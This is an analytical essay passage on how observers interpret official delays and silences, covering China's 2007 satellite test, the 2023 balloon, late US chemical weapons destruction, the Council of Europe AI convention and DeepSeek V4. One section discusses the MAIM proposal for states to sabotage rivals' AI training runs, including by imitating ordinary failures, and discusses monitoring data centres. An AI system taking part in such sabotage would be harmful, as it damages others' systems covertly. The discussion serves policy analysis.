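American officials suspected that this silence reflected weak central control rather than central planning. Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, wondered aloud how far up the Chinese government people had known about and approved the test. According to *Who Ordered the Satellite Strike?* (2007), officials presumed that President Hu Jintao knew of the programme but perhaps not the date. Hadley hoped that protests would force the matter up to Hu. But the Congressional Research Service's *China's Anti-Satellite Weapon Test* (2007) reports that Richard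 Lawless, a senior Pentagon official, called the doubts about Hu "farfetched", since Hu chaired the commission that commands the military.

Mulvenon set out three possibilities. If Hu had known nothing, the twelve days of silence would be easy to explain, because civilian leaders would have needed to investigate their own army. The silence would be harder to explain if he had known about the programme but not the test date, and hardest if he had known both. Mulvenon still thought the second possibility the most plausible. This is reasonable, because it was already unlikely that Hu knew nothing. China had tested the same weapon three times since 2004, and a programme of that size would be hard to hide from the head of the armed forces.

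He also suggested watching whether anyone was punished, and named General Chen Bingde, whose department had almost certainly run the test. That September, Chen became chief of the general staff. It is hard to believe that Hu would promote a general he had just caught running an unauthorised test, although he might have done so if he felt too weak to punish the army.

There is better evidence that the foreign ministry didn't know about the test than that Hu didn't. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2007) argued that Beijing's handling of the test strongly suggested that its diplomats had known nothing. If so, the officials who had the facts weren't the ones responsible for answering foreigners. Somebody had chosen to keep the test secret, but probably didn't intend to embarrass the foreign ministry for twelve days, so much of the delay looks like a by-product of the secrecy. The spokesman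 may also have been stonewalling for part of that time, since an official told to say nothing gives the same answer as one still waiting for instructions.

Many analysts looked for a message in the test, and some thought China wanted to push the United States into negotiating a ban on space weapons. The silence counts against this, since a government that wants to send a message usually has it ready. When China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, it proposed a world disarmament summit the same day. In 2007 the foreign ministry did not mention a treaty until a week after its first statement.

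Gregory Kulacki, who had talked to Chinese specialists about the test, made a similar point at a meeting summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2007). He argued that people who read the test as a message assume China had predicted the American reaction, but its officials were plainly unprepared for it. His colleague Jeffrey Lewis wrote on Arms Control Wonk (2007) that the Chinese participants all said technology, rather than military need, drove the decision. They had an obvious motive to play down the military purpose, but the lack of a prepared statement supports their account.

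American silence may have contributed to the surprise. The United States had monitored the earlier tests and decided not to protest. Mulvenon suggests that Beijing might have concluded that Washington would also keep quiet about a successful test. After the successful test, American officials said nothing in public for a week because they hoped China would explain itself. Beijing could have taken their silence as confirmation that it didn't need to explain.

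### The refused call of 2023

In late January 2023 a Chinese balloon carrying surveillance equipment drifted over Alaska and then across the United States. On 3 February China's foreign ministry said it was a civilian weather balloon that had blown off course, and expressed regret. An American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina the next day. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined. The Pentagon disclosed the refusal on 7 February. Two days later China's defence ministry confirmed it, saying the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

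Observers did not have to infer that this delay was strategic. It also fitted a policy that China had announced six months earlier, when it cancelled several military dialogues because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. Wilder says that President Biden also asked for contact with Xi Jinping many times during the incident and never got it. The two did not meet until November.

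In June 2023, Biden said that Xi had not known where the balloon was. If he was right, its flight over America was at least partly an accident, but China's refusal to talk about it was deliberate. As with the missile sites in Cuba, the action and the silence about it have to be judged separately.

The Wire China later wrote that the balloon incident cast doubt on Beijing's "willingness and ability" to respond quickly. The ministry's refusal of a call is good evidence that it was unwilling, but by refusing within days it showed that it was able to answer. Wilder's Chinese contacts, however, tell him that their leaders can't take such calls because "Our system does not allow for that kind of free play". A deliberate refusal may therefore also be a habit, which observers should expect in the next crisis whatever China's intentions are.

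### Who would answer now

The United States and China set up a hotline between their presidents in 1998 and a defence telephone link in 2008. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that the hotline had on occasion rung for hours in an empty room. A 1998 agreement between the two militaries covered accidents at sea and in the air, but in 2001 Beijing refused to use it for the talks on the collision and put the foreign ministry in charge.

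Prueher's informal contacts worked better. Before the collision he had got to know two men close to Jiang, one of them the head of the Bank of China, and he went through them when he thought the foreign ministry wasn't passing on his views. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a manual for American officials that is current to August 2026, recommends such a channel and says none exists today.

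The manual warns that American leaders tend to treat Chinese silence as hostile or obstructive, and advises them not to. It says Chinese leaders won't reply until they have agreed on who caused the crisis, what line to take and how they want it to end. This account draws on more than 15 years of simulations and dialogues that Swaine helped lead, so it doesn't independently confirm his earlier work. The manual also notes that some in the PLA argue that keeping Washington uncertain helps deter it, which is a reason for caution about reading every silence as ordinary delay.

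China may reply faster now than it did in 2001. The Quincy Institute reports that senior civilians can now probably watch live video from the site of an incident, and that decisions are probably quicker under Xi. But Xi has purged many officials, and those who remain may hesitate to bring him bad news. In a military incident, the head of the party's foreign affairs office would probably decide whether Xi hears of it.

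It is even less clear who would answer about AI. American and Chinese officials held their governments' first formal talks on the subject in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. No second round took place before Biden left office in January 2025, although he and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The American election or a Chinese decision to withhold talks could explain the gap, but observers can't tell which from the gap alone.

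In September 2026, after a summit, the United States announced a new AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI under human control (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). Officials may have finished the written statements beforehand, or China may not have agreed to quite what Bessent described.

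It is unclear from these public accounts which office on either side would answer a call about an AI incident, or how soon. In Geneva, the head of the foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese delegation. His predecessor Lu Shumin had led the Chinese side in the April 2001 talks. If the same department takes calls on the new channel, it may again be among the last to learn of an incident, especially one that starts in a military laboratory or a company's data centre. The American official on the call might also have to ask a company what happened.

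One easy improvement would be for governments to agree to acknowledge each other's messages within an hour or so, even if only to say that they know nothing yet. A stalling government could send the same acknowledgement, but the other side would at least know that its message had arrived.

Observers may be less patient when a machine caused the harm. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* cites research suggesting that national security experts are less forgiving of accidents by AI-directed systems than of human error, because they want to punish the rival for handing lethal decisions to a machine. In 2001, Blair could calm Rumsfeld by describing a young pilot who had taken propaganda too seriously, but an official explaining a stray autonomous drone might have no comparable human mistake to describe.

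### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Misreading a silence would matter most if governments were ready to attack each other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose a form of deterrence based on this threat. If one state tried to gain lasting dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They might begin by spying and secretly corrupting training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would try. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The three men think it already roughly describes relations between the great powers, because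 sabotage is relatively easy.

Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, but sabotage under MAIM has to come before the rival succeeds, so it depends on judging what the rival's project is for and how close it is to success. Jason Ross Arnold made this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A state that watches chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough in algorithms, or mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance.

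The threshold for acting on a suspicion, given earlier, shows how serious the second error could be. Suppose a government thinks missing a real bid would be nine times as bad as sabotaging a harmless project. It should then act once the chance of a bid passes 10 per cent. Suppose also that its estimate starts at 5 per cent, and a leading Chinese or American laboratory stops publishing. If a laboratory making a bid would go quiet 90 per cent of the time and an ordinary one 30 per cent of the time, the estimate rises to about 14 per cent. By this reasoning, one unexplained silence would justify an attack, even though the silence is still probably innocent.

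Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang partly address this problem. They argue that advanced AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and that AI companies guard their secrets so badly that foreign spies can follow much of their work. They also want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to consider inspections. Better information would help, since a spy inside the quiet laboratory might find that its staff had only been told to stop helping competitors. The threat of retaliation should also make a government treat a false alarm as more serious. Even if it thought a false alarm and a missed threat equally bad, it would act only if it judged the threat at least 50 per cent likely, and the silence would not raise the probability nearly that high.

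Training runs often fail because of faulty chips, software bugs or power problems, and a saboteur who wanted to stay hidden would imitate these failures. The victim might then blame bad luck, and the attack would deter nobody. After a few such attacks became known, engineers whose run had crashed because of an ordinary fault would have good reason to suspect a foreign government.

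## The late destruction of American chemical weapons

The United States has also been late. It promised to destroy its chemical weapons by April 2007 but did not finish until July 2023, and Iran accused it of planning to keep some of them. International inspectors counted the weapons throughout, so outsiders could check this delay much better than most.

The United States promised to destroy its chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that took effect on 29 April 1997. The treaty gave states ten years to finish and allowed them to request up to five more. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitor the destruction. According to *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), the United States declared a stockpile of about 28,000 tonnes and Russia one of about 40,000.

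When the first deadline passed in April 2007, the United States had destroyed less than half of its stock. It had 17 per cent left at the end of 2010 and 10 per cent at the end of 2011, so about 2,800 tonnes remained when the extended deadline passed in April 2012. Workers at the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky destroyed the last weapon, a rocket containing the nerve agent sarin, on 7 July 2023.

### Why it took 16 extra years

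In 1985, long before the treaty, Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of these weapons, originally by 1994. The army planned to burn them at the nine places where it stored them. On the mainland, each incinerator needed environmental permits from its state, and many people living nearby didn't want an incinerator there. At Anniston, Alabama, the army finished building an incinerator in 2001 but didn't burn the first rockets until August 2003, after long arguments over safety and emergency plans. It couldn't send the weapons to a working incinerator elsewhere because Congress had banned it in 1994 from moving them across state lines.

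Opponents of incineration in Kentucky helped persuade Congress to look for other methods. In 1996 Congress blocked money for incinerators at Blue Grass and at Pueblo, Colorado, until the Pentagon had assessed the alternatives. The Pentagon chose chemical neutralisation for both sites in 2002 and 2003. Then, as costs rose, it held back money and ordered cheaper designs. Destruction began at Pueblo only in 2015 and at Blue Grass in 2019. The other seven sites had finished by January 2012, so all the weapons left at the second deadline were at Pueblo and Blue Grass.

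The permit disputes and technical problems were ordinary delays, but the last 11 years were mostly a by-product of two decisions. Congress chose a destruction method that the depots' neighbours would accept, and the Pentagon chose for a time to spend its money elsewhere. Neither was trying to keep the weapons, though both could see that their decisions would make the treaty deadline harder to meet.

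### How Iran and Russia read the delay

At the OPCW's annual conference in November 2011, Iran's ambassador, Kazem Gharib Abadi, called the United States' coming failure to destroy its chemical weapons on time a clear case of non-compliance. In The Siasat Daily's *Iran raps US for efforts to keep chemical weapons*, he blames Washington's "efforts to maintain its stockpiles" for delaying global chemical disarmament by another decade. In *U.S. Exercises the Right of Reply to Iran*, the American ambassador, Robert Mikulak (2011), called the charge that the United States was deliberately keeping its weapons "poppycock".

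Abadi was right that the United States had broken its promise. The treaty allowed no extension beyond April 2012, whatever the reason for the delay. But his second claim, that the United States meant to keep its weapons, didn't follow from the missed deadline.

The weapons that remained were evidence against a plan to keep a useful arsenal. About five-sixths of the agent was mustard at Pueblo, in old artillery shells and mortar rounds. A government with such a plan would more likely have kept its nerve agents, and it wouldn't have left the arsenal where inspectors could count it. The remaining weapons were also at the two sites where Congress had blocked incineration, as one would expect if the change of method had caused the delay.

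Mikulak also pointed out that the United States had been open about its difficulties since 2006. That April, American officials told the OPCW that they expected to destroy only about 66 per cent of the stock by 2012. The country had destroyed 90 per cent by then. A government that is stalling has little reason to announce its failure six years ahead. Beating the forecast is weaker evidence against stalling, because the officials could have set it low.

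The United States was one of six states with declared stocks in 2006, and all six missed the original deadline of April 2007. The OPCW's *Annual Chemical Weapons Convention Conference Concludes* (2006) reports that five of them received extensions. The sixth, Albania, had only 16 tonnes to destroy, but two days before the deadline it gave notice that it would be late, reportedly because its incinerator had burned out. India and South Korea, which had about 2,000 tonnes each, finished within two years of the deadline. If honest states are almost always late, lateness is almost no evidence of a state's intentions.

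It isn't clear that Iran believed its own accusation. A year earlier, its delegation to the OPCW had urged both the United States and Russia to meet the deadline. But Abadi's 2011 speech did not mention Russia, which had about 16,000 tonnes left to America's 2,800, according to the Arms Control Association's *Accord Reached on CWC's 2012 Deadline*. Sergey Batsanov, a former chief Russian negotiator on the treaty, thought that Iran's dissent had much more to do with the dispute over its nuclear programme. The IAEA's board had passed a resolution criticising Iran ten days before the speech. If Batsanov was right, Iran was using the delay against an adversary and had not necessarily misread it. That possibility makes counts of public accusations an unreliable measure of over-attribution. But Iran also had its own reasons to care about the delay, because Iraqi chemical weapons had killed thousands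 of Iranians in the 1980s.

Russia had little reason to complain about American delays while it was late itself. In September 2017, on the day Russia destroyed the last of its declared stock, President Vladimir Putin said that the Americans had postponed their deadline three times and that their excuse about money sounded strange. Money was in fact one of the causes, but Russian doubt was understandable because the United States had the world's largest military budget.

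Russia's earlier finish was not good evidence of honesty either. In March 2018 somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent, a type that Russia had never declared. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

### What the treaty body did

OPCW members spent about two years discussing what to do about the second deadline. They could not easily move it, because a single vote against a treaty amendment defeats it. The treaty also lets members suspend a state's rights, but the OPCW's Executive Council didn't consider this a workable response to the United States and Russia. On 1 December 2011 the members instead voted 101 to 1, with Iran opposed, to keep the deadline and put the late states under closer supervision.

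The OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011) accepted that the failure had causes "unrelated to the commitment of these States Parties". Mikulak had told the conference that no delegation except Iran's seemed to doubt American intentions. The vote on the decision is consistent with his claim, but governments may also have been reluctant to offend two great powers.

Iran wanted the OPCW to declare the late states non-compliant, report them to the United Nations and set a short, fixed time limit. It had a point about the time limit, because the decision let each late state choose its own new date. But it also imposed several duties on them:

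- Each late state had to submit a plan with a completion date and the approximate quantities that each existing plant would destroy each year.
- It had to report on its progress, and on what it was doing about any problems, at every regular session of the Executive Council.
- The OPCW's director-general had to report separately, using the inspectors' own figures.
- It had to invite delegations to see its destruction plants and meet officials and, if possible, members of its parliament.

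The plans probably did the most to make the lateness checkable, because they committed each state to figures that could turn out wrong. The United States gave September 2023 as its completion date and, 11 years after submitting its plan, finished 12 weeks early. Russia gave December 2015 and missed it by almost two years. The United States destroyed almost nothing between January 2012 and March 2015 because its two remaining plants weren't ready, as its plan explained. Without that explanation, an observer who saw only the yearly tonnage might have concluded that Iran had been right.

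A state's own progress reports are weak evidence by themselves, because a stalling government can write them too. The inspectors' figures showed whether the reports were true, but not why the work was slow. The visits could help explain the delay, since a delegation could look at a half-built plant and question the legislators who controlled its budget. But a visitor would still have trouble telling whether a government was building slowly on purpose.

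None of these measures covered weapons that a state had never declared. Libya was the third state to run late, for ordinary reasons. A heating unit at its destruction plant broke in February 2011, the uprising against Muammar Gaddafi began at about the same time, and a UN embargo kept out the replacement part. But in late November, Libya's new government declared chemical weapons materials at two sites that Gaddafi's government had not disclosed. An observer could have correctly judged the delay to be innocent and still been wrong about whether Libya was hiding anything.

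### Whether late compliance is usually innocent

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states mostly try to keep their treaties, and that when they fail, the usual causes are ambiguous wording, a lack of money or skill, and the time large changes take. Chayes and Chayes therefore recommended reporting, discussion and technical help, and thought sanctions were seldom useful. The OPCW's response followed this advice closely. Its director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, had said in May 2011 that the treaty's drafters had perhaps underestimated the effort needed to destroy such large stocks safely.

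The American delay fits their account only in part. The deadline was clear, and "incapacity" is an odd description of a government that held back money for its own plants. Russia is a better example of incapacity, since it received a lot of foreign money to help destroy its weapons. The time needed for permits, new technology and construction affected nearly everyone.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied to this school of thought in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that states comply with most treaties because the treaties ask for little more than the states would have done anyway. A more demanding treaty gives its members more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger penalties. On this view, a good record under undemanding treaties can't show how states would behave under demanding ones.

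The chemical weapons case supports their reply more than it first appears to. Destroying the stockpile was difficult and cost well over $30 billion, but Congress had ordered most of it destroyed 12 years before the treaty took effect. The United States gained almost nothing militarily from being late, so the other members risked little by being patient. I hesitate to conclude from this that patience also works when a country gains from being late.

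The argument would be hard to settle with data, since governments that expect to cheat may avoid strict treaties or negotiate weaker ones. The treaties that exist are therefore a biased sample.

Researchers have more systematic evidence about a different kind of lateness, the gap between signing a treaty and ratifying it. Signing shows that a government intends to join, but it usually isn't bound until it ratifies, which often requires a vote in parliament or new laws. In *Delayed Ratification* (2013), Yoram Haftel and Alexander Thompson studied this gap in bilateral investment treaties, which protect each country's investors in the other. Many of these treaties took years to ratify even though few were controversial, and ratification tended to take longer when governments faced more constraints at home, such as a legislature that could block the treaty. This is a reason to expect domestic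 procedure to cause much of the delay. But each of these treaties has only two parties, and a government that signs a larger treaty may also wait to see what the others do.

### An AI treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. It is the first legally binding treaty on AI, and it commits its members to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories, of which only the European Union had ratified the convention. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU isn't a member state, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, including at least three from member states. It would then take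 effect after a waiting period of just over three months.

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, about 20 months after signing it. The European Parliament had given its consent on 11 March by 455 votes to 101. The EU declared that it would carry out the convention through its AI Act, which it had passed before signing. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would predict this, since the first to ratify had already written most of the law it would need.

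Switzerland decided in February 2025 to ratify, but it has to change its own laws first. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* gave the end of 2026 as the target for a draft bill for public consultation. By 28 October 2026, the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave spring 2027 for the consultation instead. The office did not explain the change, but the delay is only a few months, and several departments have to agree on a bill that covers subjects ranging from data protection to risk assessment. The government publishes its next step with a date, so outsiders will soon know if the bill is delayed again.

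Britain has not said when it will ratify. In Hansard's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026), a member of the House of Lords asked for a date on 3 February, and the minister replied with remarks about British leadership. Three weeks later, in *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, what stood in the way. He saw "no significant obstacles" and said that the necessary programme of work was extensive. The question came up again in the Lords on 23 June, in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the government again gave no date.

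No signatory had ratified when Narayan answered, so observers could infer very little from Britain's lateness. His explanation is also plausible, but it doesn't fit well with other things ministers said. In June the government described the convention as flexible and said that it created no new human rights obligations, which makes it harder to see why the work would take so long. Narayan had also told the committee that it was "still an open question" whether the convention would mean wider duties for private companies, so the government may have been undecided as well as busy. One committee member mentioned rumours that Britain's wish for a technology deal with the United States was weakening its ties with other countries. Wanting such a deal would be a motive for waiting, but a rumour is poor evidence, and Narayan replied that he was working with many governments.

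The United States signed under President Biden but hasn't ratified either. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. This looks more like a change of policy than a delay. Britain, Switzerland and the United States have the same blank space in a table of ratifications, so an observer has to read each government's statements to tell them apart.

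### Late parties in an agreement to pace AI

Governments that wanted to slow AI development together could borrow some of the OPCW's measures. Suppose two governments agree to install monitoring equipment in all their large data centres within a year, so that each can check that the other isn't training models above an agreed size. One of them then falls behind schedule.

Progress reports would help if they followed a plan, made in advance, that set how many data centres to equip each month. The other government could then see whether the late one was keeping to its revised schedule, as the United States did. It would also help to require a government that expects to miss the date to say so as soon as it knows, give the cause and propose a new date. A government that was stalling could do all of this, but each specific excuse would give inspectors something to check. If it blamed a shortage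 of parts, for example, they could ask to see the orders.

Inspectors could count the equipped data centres and confirm that the others were still unequipped. They would have much more trouble finding an undeclared data centre and, like the rival states under MAIM, could miss a breakthrough in algorithms. As in Libya, they would learn little about the rest from honest reports on the declared sites.

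The biggest difference is that the United States gained nothing from its old mustard shells while their destruction was delayed, whereas a data centre still without monitoring could be training a forbidden model. Training might take only a few months, so reports a few times a year, like those to the OPCW's Executive Council, would be too infrequent. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom thought that demanding agreements of this kind needed penalties.

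One option is to require any data centre without monitoring to stay switched off, whatever the reason for the delay. The late government would then gain nothing by stalling, and the other government would not have to guess its motives. The rule would be hard on an honest government with an unreliable supplier, and that government might be tempted to hide the problem or refuse to sign in the first place. Inspectors would also have to check that the data centre was off, which they could probably do by measuring its electricity use.

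## The long wait for DeepSeek V4

Unlike the American chemical weapons programme, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave outsiders no promised date or published plan to check its progress against. In January 2025 it released R1, a cheap AI model that performed about as well as its American rivals, and US technology shares fell. Its next major model, V4, took another 15 months. The company did not explain the delay, so observers supplied their own reasons.

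| Date | What outsiders could see |
| --- | --- |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, based on its V3 model of December 2024. |
| 14 August 2025 | Journalists report that DeepSeek has put off its next model, R2, after trouble with chips made by Huawei. |
| Mid-February to early March 2026 | Three rumoured launch dates for V4 pass. |
| Early April 2026 | The Information, a technology news site, reports that V4 can run on Huawei's latest chips. |
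| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek releases a preview of V4. |
| Late July 2026 | An apparent transcript of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors circulates online. |

*DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) gives V4's release date. DeepSeek had never publicly set a date, so V4 was late only by other people's expectations. The company released smaller updates in the meantime, such as V3.2.

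### Guesses during the silence

A technical explanation for the delay was published eight months before V4 appeared. According to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025), the company had failed to train its new model on Huawei chips, which government officials had encouraged it to use. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025) attributes the story to three anonymous sources.

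By the following March, some observers were considering whether the delay was deliberate. On 15 March, Intelligibberish's blog post *DeepSeek V4 Is the AI Industry's Biggest Tease* (2026) suggested that the silence "may be deliberate positioning" until the right geopolitical moment. Its example was 5 March, when China's parliament was discussing self-reliance in AI. But that date had already passed without a launch, which should have counted against the theory. The post also offered more ordinary explanations, such as the possibility that a model handling text, images and video together needed more tuning than DeepSeek had expected.

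Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, argued that one missed date was a product schedule but three were a pattern, and "Patterns have causes." The missed dates were the Lunar New Year, late February and early March. The website went on to discuss difficulty with Huawei's chips as the cause, which was a reasonable guess. But the three dates fell within about three weeks, so a single ordinary hold-up would make DeepSeek miss them all. Suppose that at the Lunar New Year, on 17 February, V4 was on average 60 days from release, with the same chance of coming out on each day. It would then miss every date up to 10 March 70 per cent of the time. Three missed dates were therefore only slightly more informative than one, and since DeepSeek had promised none of them, they may have shown only that the rumours were wrong.

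In early April the news agency AFP asked two analysts about the delay. eNCA and The Standard both carried the story as *Waiting for DeepSeek*, The Standard by 9 April. Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research said that moving from Nvidia's chips to Chinese ones would take "substantial re-engineering", which could slow development. Stephen Wu, who founded the investment fund Carthage Capital, blamed the difficulty of building advanced models without free access to Nvidia's best hardware. Both explanations involve chips, but Sun's starts with a Chinese decision to switch suppliers and Wu's with American export controls. Wu also thought that V4 could shock American technology shares again.

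Observers should have inferred very little from DeepSeek's silence. Intelligibberish noted that the company typically makes no official statements about its plans. If it is quiet before every release, its silence before this one is neutral news, in Milgrom's sense, about whether the model is ready.

According to *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing*, DeepSeek gave Chinese chipmakers early access to V4 before the launch, but not Nvidia or AMD. Developers normally let chipmakers prepare for a major model, so an observer could fairly conclude that DeepSeek was taking a side over chips. That made it tempting to treat the long wait as part of the same policy, much as it was tempting to see strategy in the exposed missile sites in Cuba.

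### What came out afterwards

The most detailed account of the delay comes from Zhou Xinyu, a reporter at the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, in an article translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026). Zhou attributed the delay to DeepSeek moving its training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, and to changes in how the company made decisions. In mid-2025 the company had what Zhou called "a relatively serious case of training failure". An insider said that staff disagreed about the direction of training, and that Liang made demands that were hard to reconcile with the practical work.

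The insider's description fits Model III, Allison's bargaining explanation. Unlike Bundy in 1962, Zhou had someone who claimed to know about the disagreement. The timing also matches the reports of August 2025, which makes the failure more credible. But the same few employees may have talked to both sets of journalists, so the match is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be.

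Zhou also found that DeepSeek had put off work on generating images and video because it lacked computing power and cash. The Shanghai news site The Paper listed core researchers who had left DeepSeek for Tencent, ByteDance, Xiaomi and another firm. Their departures may have slowed V4, but the long wait may also have encouraged people to leave.

The only official account is the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes "notable instability challenges" during training. V4 is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a routing component sends each piece of text to a few of several hundred specialised parts, called experts. A model's error should mostly fall during training, but V4's sometimes jumped. The engineers could go back to an earlier saved version, but the jumps would return. They traced the problem to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make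 worse.

The engineers found two remedies. One was to choose the experts using a slightly older copy of the model, so that the routing and the rest of the network no longer changed in step. This added about 20 per cent to training time while it was running, so the system turned it on only after a jump and later turned it off. The other was to cap the extreme values. They admitted they did not fully understand why either worked.

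This shows that DeepSeek had real technical trouble, but it is weak evidence about the delay. The engineers did not say when the jumps happened or how much time they lost. They also wrote that any model of this kind and size is difficult to train, so we should expect them to mention such trouble whether or not the company then held the model back. They linked the jumps to the model's design, not to any make of chip.

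V4's performance is more informative. According to the technical report, V4's reasoning is about three to six months behind that of the best models. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), compared it with American models that were roughly half a year old. A finished AI model loses value quickly. If V4 had been ready at the Lunar New Year, DeepSeek could have released it when those American models were two months newer. The company would have needed a strong reason to wait until 24 April, and it is hard to see what it gained by doing so.

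The day before the launch, the White House formally accused Chinese organisations of copying American models on an industrial scale. An observer could still read the launch date as political, but DeepSeek could hardly have planned months of delay around an accusation it did not know was coming. Somebody who looks for a significant event near a launch date will usually find one, much as Londoners saw patterns in the bombing.

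### The leaked investor meeting

In late July 2026, a Chinese transcript of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors spread online. One copy, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文*, includes a note that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. The Lowdown, a newsletter that published parts in English, added a similar warning. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that Bloomberg could not verify the text either, and that DeepSeek did not immediately answer its questions. It also cites sources who said DeepSeek had suspended a new funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments. This suggests that the transcript comes from a real meeting, but not that every line is accurate.

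In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek had rather little computing power in 2025. By the time he spoke, it had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, but most had arrived in the previous month or two, too late to help much with V4. Huawei had promised DeepSeek about 16,000 chips, and could not make enough for it to train a much larger model that year.

He also describes a company that could easily run late without anyone planning it. DeepSeek makes major decisions by consensus, and Liang tries to keep assigned projects, such as releasing V4, to no more than half of his employees' time. They spend the rest on whatever research interests them and seldom work overtime. Liang thought losing key staff was the only serious risk, and that other setbacks might delay DeepSeek by perhaps a year but would not stop it.

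These remarks support an ordinary explanation, but Liang was speaking to potential investors just after his company had taken 15 months over a model, so he had reason to present slowness as patience. He also told them that time was one of the few things that would eventually separate AI companies, and that a few months either way made a difference. So he seems to have cared about delay, even if he could tolerate it.

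### Strategic chips and an unplanned delay

Observers who suspected that politics had something to do with V4 were right, because DeepSeek's choice of Huawei's chips was strategic. Why the model was late is a separate question. Chinese officials had encouraged the choice of chips, and according to index.vn's *After 15 months of silence*, 36Kr's commentary took "encouraged" to mean something stronger. McGuire wrote that DeepSeek had adapted V4 to run on Huawei's chips "reportedly at Beijing's direction". Liang seems to have shared the aim. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which analyses the leaked minutes, reports that his main reason for buying from Huawei was to support a Chinese hardware industry.

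They had much less reason to think that anyone wanted V4 to be late. A government that hopes to show off its country's chips gains nothing from a flagship model that falls months behind its rivals. In its article on V4, ChinaTalk judged that DeepSeek had carried more of the burden of proving Chinese chips than other companies. It wrote that DeepSeek had lost money and staff as a result, and that the burden had probably led to the failed training run, which delayed V4 by months. If so, much of the delay was a by-product of DeepSeek's choice of chips.

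Both camps were therefore partly right. There was a technical failure, and much of the trouble came from a decision that people who saw a national strategy had correctly identified. But the decision was not meant to cause the wait, and some people who saw the technical failure wrongly treated it as bad luck.

DeepSeek's managers could have accepted a delay without wanting one, so it can be called unintended even if they knew that changing chips would take time. Congress accepted a delay in the same way when it changed how the army would destroy its chemical weapons. DeepSeek surely would have been pleased to get the same model on the same chips six months earlier, whereas a company waiting for a political moment would have held the model back until then.

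A better objection is that the chips may explain only part of the 15 months. ChinaTalk concluded that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia chips after all. If the company gave up on training with Huawei's chips in the summer of 2025, it needed about eight more months. It presumably spent some of them retraining from the start and some adapting the finished model to run on Huawei's hardware. The shortage of computing power, the unstable training and the departures probably account for some of the rest, and the shortage was partly caused by American export controls. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the delay each cause explains.

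Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, took the opposite view and said that the delay pointed to a strategic shift toward Chinese chips. It said DeepSeek had chosen not to hurry and had spent months reworking its software for Huawei's hardware. The Bloomberg story on these comments, published by The Edge Singapore as *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* (2026), is dated 25 May. But it describes V4 as a few days old, so the account probably posted the comments on Sunday 26 April.

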